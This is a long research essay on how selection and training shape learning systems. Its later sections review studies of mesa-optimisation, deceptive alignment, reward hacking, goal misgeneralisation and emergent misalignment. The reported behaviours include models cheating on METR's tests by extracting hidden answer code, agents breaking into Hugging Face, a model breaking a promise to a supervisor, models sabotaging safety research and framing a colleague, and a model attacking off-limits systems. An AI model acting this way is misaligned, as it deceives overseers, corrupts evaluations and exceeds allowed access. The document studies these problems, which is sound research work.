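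In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Ba, Zheng and colleagues dispute this explanation. They found that the improvement on the trained task came from a small share of the changes, the larger ones, and that with suitable settings the model mostly kept its other abilities. They think the earlier models had fitted too closely to small sets of training problems. This could be part of the answer, but Hoy and colleagues used the same 200 problems per task for both methods, and general knowledge fell with only one of them.

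Ba and colleagues also found an advantage for evolution strategies. GRPO raised the chance of a correct first answer more than evolution strategies did. But in 15 of 18 comparisons after training on simple mathematics problems, a model trained with GRPO was less likely than the untrained model to produce at least one correct answer in 16 tries, and also in 32. Evolution strategies improved all three measures on average. GRPO seems to concentrate the model on a few ways of solving a problem, while evolution strategies keep more of them available.

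For now, evolution strategies mostly adjust models that gradient descent has already trained. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that using them to train a language model from scratch requires a large population of copies. But Ba and colleagues found that larger models need fewer copies once they are already trained.

### Equal loss, different models

GRPO and evolution strategies reached similar scores with very different parameters because a large network has many more parameters than the training task can determine. Some differences, such as two internal units being swapped along with all their connections, don't change any of the network's answers. Others affect what the model does in new situations.

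Suppose a model gives the answer au + bv, where u and v are two features of a photograph, such as a cow and the grass under it. In training, u and v are always equal, and the right answer is 2u. Every pair of parameters for which a + b = 2 then has a loss of zero. What gradient descent finds depends on things other than the loss:

- **Starting point.** The slopes for a and b are always equal, so both parameters change by the same amount. A run that starts at a = 0 and b = 0 ends at 1 and 1. A run that starts at 3 and 0 ends at 2.5 and −0.5.
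- **Training method.** If the steps for a are three times as large as those for b, the run that starts at 0 and 0 ends at 1.5 and 0.5. With evolution strategies, a and b would keep wandering along the line on which they add up to 2.

For a cow on a beach, u is 1 and v is 0, and the three models trained by gradient descent output 1, 2.5 and 1.5. The training loss gives no reason to prefer any of these outputs over the others.

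The order of the examples can matter too. Suppose the loss x⁴ − 4x² + x is the average for two training examples, whose losses are x⁴ − 4x² + 2x and x⁴ − 4x². The program starts at x = 0.13, uses a step size of 0.05 and alternates between them. x ends up in the deep dip if the program begins with the first example and in the shallow one if it begins with the second. The step size can also determine which dip x ends up in. From x = 2.1, a step size of 0.05 leads to the shallow dip, while a step size of 0.1 takes x over the hump and into the deep one.

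A network's architecture, the way its units are connected, also favours some solutions over others. Grimmer gives the example of convolutional networks, which process images. Their design builds in the assumptions that nearby parts of an image belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A network without this design might fit the same training images equally well but fail to recognise a cow that has moved to the other side of the picture.

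Large networks seem to be more like the line of equal solutions than like the two separate dips. In the example with two dips, the point halfway between the solutions has a loss of −0.08, far worse than either solution. Hoy and colleagues mixed the parameters of their two trained models in proportions of one quarter, one half and three quarters, and the mixtures did about as well as the originals or better. This may not hold for networks in general, because both models started from the same trained model and differed only in the last stage of training.

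Even the same training method can produce different results. Hoy and colleagues repeated the training on four tasks with three different sets of random numbers. The evolution-strategy models scored similarly on the last task, reading comprehension, with an average of 87.5 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.6 points. On the arithmetic task, which had stopped affecting the reward 300 rounds earlier, the average was 64.9 per cent and the standard deviation was 8.8 points, nearly 15 times as large. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely.

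## What happens when the standard of selection changes or is absent?

With a fixed loss function, gradient descent keeps lowering the loss as long as its steps are small. Engineers can also let the standard change during training, or select at random. Researchers can therefore use machine learning to test Hull's claim that a process has a global direction only if its goal stays fixed.

### Two learners and one product

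Suppose that one learner controls a number x and another controls a number y. The first follows its slope to make the product xy smaller, and the second follows its slope to make it larger. The slope of xy is y for the first learner and x for the second, so with a step size of 0.1 the updates are

new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

If both numbers start at 1, x falls to 0.9 and y rises to 1.1. Each step is a local improvement, because the change in x alone would have lowered the product to 0.9 and the change in y alone would have raised it to 1.1. With both changes, the product is 0.99, and each learner now faces a different slope.

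The learners would stop only at x = 0 and y = 0, where both slopes are zero, but they circle this point about once every 63 steps and drift away from it. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that each step multiplies the squared distance from the point by 1 + η², where η is the step size. Here this factor is 1.01, so after 100 steps the learners are about 1.64 times as far from the point as they were at the start. If they take turns instead of moving at the same time, their distance stays bounded, but they still circle without settling.

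A different learning method can change this. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (2022) studies a variant in which each learner also uses its previous slope. In the usual form of this variant, the learner moves by twice its current slope minus the previous one, as if the latest change in the slope were going to continue. With the same step size, this brings the pair to about 0.6 times its original distance from the point of balance after 100 steps. Each learner's slope still changes at every step, but the formula xy and the point of balance stay the same.

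Generative adversarial networks (GANs) involve a similar contest between two neural networks. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator trains to produce images that the discriminator gets wrong, so the generator's standard changes whenever the discriminator does. Researchers often use games like xy as a simple model of this training, according to *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019). *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) finds similar cycles in a class of games that is closer to real GANs.

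Even so, GANs have learned to produce realistic faces. The generator has a fixed target because the collection of real photographs stays the same while the discriminator changes. It may still fail to reach that target, since, as *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) points out, gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium even when one exists.

### Why self-play works in chess

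In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, so its opponents change as fast as it does. Self-play has still produced very strong chess and Go programs. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on strength being transitive, meaning that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones.

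The Elo system, which chess players use, assumes something like this. It gives each player a rating, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two players' ratings. In suitable units,

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference))

Anything that raises an agent's rating then helps it against every opponent, so the opponents can change without changing the direction of improvement. Stronger opponents also keep the agent learning. Against an equal opponent, raising the agent's rating by 0.1 increases its chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points. Against an opponent 5 units weaker, the same rise adds less than 0.07 percentage points, because the agent already wins more than 99 per cent of its games. An agent that always trained against the same beginner would soon get almost no signal about how to improve.

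Self-play fails in rock-paper-scissors, where every new agent beats the one before it but the fourth is the same as the first. Balduzzi and colleagues study a broad class of games in which two players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss. They prove that every game in this class is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or lack information, as in poker and the computer game StarCraft.

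Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that even Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their proof, players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then win or lose on purpose depending on the opponent's signal. Such strategies are weak, and people would hardly ever play them. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that real games are shaped like a spinning top, with many cycles among middling strategies but few among the best, where the result depends mostly on skill. They found this shape in the nine games they analysed.

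Cycles are also a reason to train against many past opponents. Suppose that strategies fall into layers and each strategy beats all those in lower layers, so cycles occur only within a layer. An agent that only has to beat its predecessor can cycle within its layer forever. But if the training population contains the whole layer, a new agent that beats the whole population must come from a higher layer.

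### Rewarding difference instead of success

Self-play still rewards winning, but some researchers have tried to do without any such objective. They hoped for open-ended evolution, which would keep producing new forms as life does, and built simulated worlds in which programs only had to survive and reproduce. In one of these, Tierra, parasites evolved, followed by programs immune to them. But Lehman and Stanley (2011) report in *Abandoning Objectives* that such worlds eventually struggle to produce anything new. They propose a method called novelty search, which rewards novelty directly.

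Their main experiment evolved small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot can sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of choosing which networks would reproduce:

- **Closeness to the goal.** A network scored more if its robot finished nearer the goal.
- **Novelty.** A network scored more if its robot finished far from where other robots had finished. The comparison covered the current population and an archive of earlier networks.
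- **Chance.** Every network received a random score, so there was no standard at all.

They ran each method 40 times on two mazes, testing up to 250,000 networks per run.

| Selection by | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average networks tested | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Chance | 21 | – | 4 |

The hard maze has dead ends that bring the robot close to the goal, and it has to move away from the goal to get out of them. Networks that began to find the right route therefore scored worse and tended to die out. This is Wright's problem of low peaks again. Lehman and Stanley compare it to a finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens when you push them together. Robots also reach the dead ends under novelty search, but once several have finished in one, finishing there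 again scores low.

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley go further and suggest that searching for a fixed objective may limit what a search can achieve. They argue that the more ambitious the objective, the less useful its gradient is for finding a way to reach it. This directly challenges the idea that progress depends on a fixed goal, but the maze experiment supports their argument only under certain conditions.

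Novelty search needs the maze to be enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs and selection for closeness to the goal solved it in 2, a difference that was not significant. A robot outside the maze can keep finishing in new places without learning anything about how to get through it.

Novelty search also requires someone to decide what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final position, which also determines whether it has reached the goal. Novelty search still worked when they divided the maze into 16 squares and ignored differences within a square, although it took about three times as long. But when robots counted as different only if they finished at different distances from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. This measure treats two robots at the same distance as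 the same, even if they are on opposite sides of a wall.

Novelty search therefore has a standard that keeps changing, because a place that once earned a high score earns a low one after other robots have been there. The search still has a kind of global direction, since robots reach more and more of the maze. Lehman and Stanley also expect behaviour to become more complex as the simple options run out, much as Gould thought life had spread away from its lower limit. But some of this increase is built in, because their algorithm starts with small networks and adds connections. Yet in the medium maze, the successful networks from novelty search were simpler than those selected by closeness to the goal, with about 25 connections on average compared with 67.

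### AlphaEvolve

Researchers now also use language models to produce the variants. The model reads a program and proposes a change, so its guesses are more like a scientist's than like random mutations. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a first program and an evaluator, code that scores proposed solutions. The system repeatedly picks programs from a database, prompts language models to improve them, scores the results and stores the promising ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the evaluator as the fitness function.

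Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work requires. Google has since applied the system to practical problems, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) claims that the system raised a model's success rate at finding workable solutions to electricity-grid problems from 14 to over 88 per cent.

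The mathematical results come close to Hull's picture of science, because the number of multiplications a method needs never changes. But the system works only where a program can score the solutions, which excludes most laboratory experiments.

AlphaEvolve may divide the programs into separate populations or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, instead of simply keeping the highest scorers overall (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). This reduces the risk that the search gets stuck, for the same reason that novelty helped in the maze.

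The evaluator sets the standard of selection. It stays the same within a run, but people may change it between runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead to valid solutions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves programs that its users want, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code. It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test.

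The experiment starts with a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading and editing software. The agent looks at its past failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, but the underlying language model never changes. The resulting agent tries to solve problems from a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive. Every agent in the archive can become a parent, but those with high scores and few offspring are more likely to.

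After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems it attempted from the SWE-bench benchmark, while the original agent solved 20 per cent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 problems used to guide the search, but from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The full set gives the better estimate of the improvement, because an agent may score well on those 50 problems partly by luck or because it suits them in particular.

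Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice as much as the original agent. The best agent from the Polyglot run showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent compared with the original agent's 20 per cent.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, the system did worse, because one bad change made further improvements harder. It also did worse when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the agents had become better at improving agents.

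The benchmark and the rule for choosing parents are fixed, and the agents cannot edit them. Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which measures an agent's promise based on its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents. This would remove the fixed standard, and if the agents could influence the tasks, they might raise their scores by making the tasks easier.

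### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a changing standard to evolve programs called warriors for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, a language model repeatedly modifies warriors to find one that does well against the champions of previous rounds. The winner then joins the opponents for the next round. The standard changes every round, but by less each time, because each new opponent is a smaller share of the total.

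For comparison, the team evolved warriors against fixed opponents, with a separate run for each of 294 warriors written by people. For 96.3 per cent of these opponents, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie. But the average evolved warrior could do so against only 27.9 per cent, so most were specialists.

The warriors became more general when their opponents changed. Over 96 runs, the average champion could beat or tie with a growing share of 317 human-written warriors that the researchers had kept for testing. One particularly good warrior beat or tied with 84.5 per cent of them. The average rose even when each champion had to face only its immediate predecessor. Later champions had evolved for longer, which may explain some of the increase, but evolving for longer against one opponent could instead have made the warriors more specialised.

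Keeping old opponents also reduced cycles, as expected from the layered games. The team found 77 per cent fewer groups of three champions that beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors when warriors faced all earlier champions than when they faced only the latest.

Champions from different runs also became more alike in how they performed against the test warriors, though not in their code. Similarly, bacteria evolved resistance to trimethoprim through different versions of the same gene. The champions' convergence was weak, however, and showed up only in averages over many runs. At the rate Kumar and colleagues estimated, full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds.

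### Does the goal have to stay put?

If Hull's claim is about the standard that applies at each step, these results count against it. The warriors in Core War became better at beating unfamiliar opponents while the standard for selecting them kept changing, and novelty search reached the end of a maze that a search with a fixed goal failed to solve.

Hull could reply that the rules of Core War and the walls of the maze stayed the same, just as the laws of nature do while scientists move from one problem to another. I think this defence is fair, but fixed rules aren't enough to explain the direction. The rules of rock-paper-scissors never change either, yet self-play in that game cycles through the same strategies. Direction seems to depend on whether success by one standard carries over to the next. In chess it usually does, because a move that exploits a weakness in one opponent's position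 will work against other opponents in the same position.

The experiments don't show whether a fixed background is necessary, because all of them had one. A further experiment could change the rules of Core War in every round, for example by altering what some instructions do, and then test the champions under rules that had not been used before. If the champions kept getting better, Hull would have to look for something that all the sets of rules had in common.

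## Does a trained AI system adopt the objective it was trained on?

The champions in Core War got better at winning, but they were only instructions for moving data around a computer's memory, and none of them had winning as a goal. A language model is a harder case because it can represent many goals, including the one its developers intended and the score they used in training. The loss function alone doesn't determine whether the model will pursue either goal, since very different models can reach the same loss.

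### Optimised for one thing, optimising for another

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, what somebody optimised it to do, from its goal, what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in the bottle, because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap has no goal because it doesn't search for anything itself.

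"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. An image classifier generally isn't an optimiser, but a network that compared plans by their predicted results would be, and the paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. The base objective is the criterion that training applies to the network, and the mesa-objective is the criterion that the network applies to its own options. Developers choose the base objective, but nobody chooses the mesa-objective, which is whatever gradient descent found that did well in training.

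Suppose an agent earns a point for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will earn the same points. They will behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent pseudo-aligned if its objective matches the base objective in training but not everywhere else.

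Inner alignment is their term for matching the mesa-objective to the base objective, and outer alignment is their term for matching the base objective to what the developers want. Inner alignment fails when an agent heads for red things instead of pursuing the base objective, and outer alignment fails when the scoring gives points for bad work. They also describe deceptive alignment, in which a network does well by the base objective only as a means to some other end, so its behaviour in training could look perfect.

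All this showed what could happen but not how often. Hubinger and colleagues said that the conditions under which training produces optimisers were very poorly understood, and they were unsure whether a system needs internal search to pursue a coherent goal.

### What reward does to a model

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner attacked the common assumption that a system trained on reward will come to seek reward. He pointed to what reward does in the usual training methods. In a simple case, a model chooses between actions A and B, and picks A with probability

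p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x measures how strongly it favours A. If it picks A and earns a reward r, the training program adds ηr(1 − p) to x, where η is the step size. With x = 0, η = 0.1 and a reward of 10, x rises to 0.5 and the probability of A rises from 50 to 62 per cent. The number 10 enters the training program's arithmetic, but the model never has to receive it or have any concept of it.

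Turner concluded that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, its network is probably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens the link between seeing rubbish and picking it up. Training can strengthen a plan to obtain reward only if the network already makes such plans. Turner also rejected the argument that selecting for high reward must produce systems that seek reward, because the same process selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward, such as reaching a red object.

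*Two notions of a goal* discusses his claim in terms of target states and success metrics. A target state is what an agent acts to bring about, while a success metric scores the results and so changes what the agent aims at later. A model that stops learning once its developers release it keeps acting on its targets, but no metric updates them any longer. People go on learning, so in them both processes run at once. Reward is a success metric, and showing that it is also a target takes a further argument. In the terms used for the weasel program, an external goal need not become a represented goal.

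The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Gwern's claim is most plausible for programs that search for the action with the highest predicted reward, because their designers built that target in. Turner was mainly discussing methods without such a search.

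Language models raise another difficulty for his argument. Their pretraining text usually includes a lot about rewards, tests and graders, so they may well already have computations about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it by default.

### The coin at the end of the level

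In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that stays capable but pursues the wrong goal. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random place that the agent could reach.

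The agent still got through the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had apparently learned to move right, which had always worked and is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin.

An agent that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it ran on past coins that it missed.

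When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much better at going after it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent follow the coin wherever it appeared. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. So it is hard to predict how much variety in training is enough.

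Sometimes it isn't obvious which objective the agent should have learned. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, and nothing in its training separated colour from shape. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

A network may also lack a single objective. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the CoinRun network that chooses moves had learned to favour a direction, while the part that predicts future reward had learned to favour a place.

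CoinRun shows that a system can pursue a correlate of its training objective, but it can't be used to test whether a system pursues the coin or the points, because in the game a system gets the points exactly when it gets the coin.

### Three motives with the same behaviour

A model that does well in training might pursue the score itself, things that went with a high score, or the aim its developers intended. In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model as a way to compare these possibilities. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, restates it.

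The model concerns "cognitive patterns", meaning the parts of a system's processing that drive its actions. An action in training affects the reward, the reward affects which patterns training strengthens, and the strengthened patterns influence what the system does after release. Patterns should therefore be more likely to survive if the actions they produce help to preserve them. The post describes three kinds that would do well:

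- Fitness-seekers want influence after release, or something close to its cause, such as reward.
- Schemers want reward only because it lets them survive training and pursue some other long-term goal.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower aims that happened to pay in training, such as agreeing with users or writing the expected test answers directly into a program.

Fitness-seekers and schemers both pursue the score, at least during training, while kludges pursue correlates of it. A system with the intended aim does equally well only if the scoring is sound. Suppose an honest model solves 60 per cent of its tasks, and 5 per cent of the tasks have a flaw that lets a dishonest model get full marks. An equally able dishonest model would then score 62 per cent to the honest model's 60. Training can amplify this small difference over many steps.

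The three motives predict the same behaviour on familiar tasks with sound scoring, so distinguishing them requires other situations.

| Situation | Seeks the score | Seeks correlates of the score | Holds the intended aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task, sound scoring | Does the task | Does the task | Does the task |
| A correlate stops going with the score | Drops the correlate | Follows the correlate | Drops the correlate |
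| The scoring has a flaw | Exploits it, in new ways if necessary | Exploits it in ways that paid in training | Does the task anyway |
| The model's belief about what the grader rewards changes | Changes its behaviour | Mostly carries on | Mostly carries on |
| There is no grader | Depends on what else it wants | Mostly carries on | Does the task |

The post warns that the behavioural selection model leaves out a lot. An AI system may change its aims by reflecting on them, which the post suggests might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Systems that communicate and keep memories could pick up aims from one another after release. The model also leaves out how a pattern arises. If Turner is right, this is a serious omission, because gradient descent makes small changes to the current network and may never reach the pattern that would score best.

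### Exploiting the score

Current models often exploit flaws in how they are scored, which AI researchers call reward hacking. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). It defined cheating as trying to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

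The model's measured ability depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

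METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

A model that cared only about the intended aim would not do this unless it misunderstood the rules, and misunderstanding is unlikely to explain every case. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that AI agents sometimes exploit tests even while mentioning an instruction not to. But it also cites Thaman's finding that models gave an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of reward hacking episodes, which suggests that they often present an exploit as a legitimate solution.

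Cheating is weaker evidence that a model seeks the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes how a model could cheat purely out of habit, marking difficult tests to be skipped without reasoning about how its work will be scored. The behaviour of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026 looks less like habit. METR concluded that August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

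A model's written reasoning also doesn't show conclusively whether it has adopted the training objective. When the reasoning mentions getting a high reward, this may refer only to the aim of doing the task well. A belief about the grader may also affect the model's actions without appearing in its reasoning.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI testing company Apollo Research looked for a more direct test. If a model seeks the score, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about what earns a high score change.

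They could not simply state the grader's preferences in a prompt, because capable models may recognise this as a test. In one case, a model decided to side with the user against the grader on the ground that this was what graders would reward. Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, textbooks and papers. For one copy, these described a grader that rewarded a certain style of code and a developer that preferred the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

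grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

A model that follows the grader will have a large positive gap, one that follows the developer will have a negative gap, and one that writes code in its usual style will have a gap near zero. Using two copies also guards against a model picking up a style only because it has read about it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) draws its main results from copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. The change over training was much smaller when the invented documents set users, developers and an imaginary European law against one another, so the models had not simply become more obedient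 to whoever had a preference.

The team then tested a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. Late in training, the model broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time if they had described one that rewarded honesty. Earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

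This is hard to explain if the late model valued honesty. It is also hard to explain if the model had only a collection of habits, since the two copies had the same habits until they read the documents. Of the three hypotheses, score-seeking fits best. The method also gave sensible results where Højmark and colleagues knew roughly what to expect. They trained models to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and in a set of short Python tasks each model followed the preferences of the party it had learned to flatter. In a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a non-profit, had trained to exploit tests, the grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the ordinary version. A second model, which Redwood thought had learned the habit less thoroughly, changed much less.

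The result is weak evidence of how common score-seeking is in models that companies release, because those models have gone through safety training. It also doesn't show that the models valued reward for its own sake. A schemer would also follow the grader as long as the grader mattered to its plans, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that covers both cases. They add that a model may follow graders in tasks that resemble its training and behave quite differently in ordinary conversation.

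### When there is no grader

A model whose only objective was a high score would have no particular reason to misbehave when misbehaving didn't raise the score. Two groups of experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models that exploit tests stay harmless in other situations.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models that had learned to exploit coding tests also misbehaved in other ways. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when learning a narrow lesson leads a model to misbehave broadly.

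Jose and Stastny found a similar effect in a smaller, openly available model, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail. The instructions hinted that the model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. Jose and Stastny measured misbehaviour in simulated conversations and in two scenarios, one of which let the model frame a colleague for breaking the law. Misbehaviour rose at about the time the model learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or when the researchers repaired the tests.

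*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides another open setting for such experiments and reports that exploits learned there carry over to unfamiliar kinds of task. A broad habit of cheating could explain that result, but it would not explain why a model would frame a colleague, since doing so does not help it pass any tests.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) got a different result with a much larger model in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 environments from real training that they knew it could exploit. In simulations, the resulting model attacked off-limits computer systems to get a better score, which it never did before this training. But when there was no clear grader, or no misbehaviour that would have earned a high reward, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve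 itself or sought reward beyond the task at hand.

This is close to what score-seeking predicts. The sabotage in Anthropic's earlier study and the framing in Jose and Stastny's study do not fit that prediction, and look more like a change in the model's general character. The experiments used different models, tasks and tests, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

The larger model's good behaviour is also limited evidence that it is aligned. An alignment evaluation has a grader even if the scenario doesn't mention one, and a score-seeker that suspected this would behave well. Qi and colleagues say it is very hard to tell from ordinary evaluations that their model is misaligned.

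### Teaching a different lesson with the same data

If exploiting tests changes a model's character, the change may depend on what the exploit seems to mean. Researchers have tested this with inoculation prompting, in which they tell a model to produce the unwanted behavior during training and leave the instruction out afterwards.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained without an added instruction, the model used both Spanish and capitals in other conversations. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once the instruction was removed, though still often in capitals. When the training instruction was to use capitals, the model answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.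 In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish half included the Spanish instruction, the trained model answered in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the unwanted habit less surprising. Suppose a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1 per cent without the instruction and 90 per cent with it. Gradient descent raises the word's internal score in proportion to one minus its probability, so it pushes the model towards Spanish about ten times as strongly without the instruction. The instruction doesn't make the capitals less surprising, so the model still has to learn them.

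The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and answers that expressed odd tastes in art and music. All three datasets made the models misbehave more widely. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training substantially reduced this. With insecure code, an instruction saying that the model's code often had a subtle error also worked, but a version that didn't mention the error did not. Tan and colleagues think that without the instruction, a model picks up malicious intent from the examples and becomes more malicious in general, whereas the instruction gives another explanation for the examples.

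Jose and Stastny found that this also works in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own examples. They told the model, for instance, that exploiting the tests counted as aligned behaviour in this case. It still learned to exploit them, but it scored about the same for wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to do so. The rule for rewarding answers was the same with and without the instruction, so that rule cannot have determined the model's wider behaviour. Turner's account fits this well. Training could strengthen a tendency to follow instructions when the instruction was present, but had to strengthen something more like a willingness to cheat when it was absent.

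Inoculation is not fully reliable. Jose and Stastny mention another replication of the Anthropic study, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, found that instructions work better if they bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many instructions fail to bring it out at all, perhaps because the untrained model refuses harmful requests. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculated model could still become broadly malicious if somebody later told it that it wrote insecure code, and they could not explain why.

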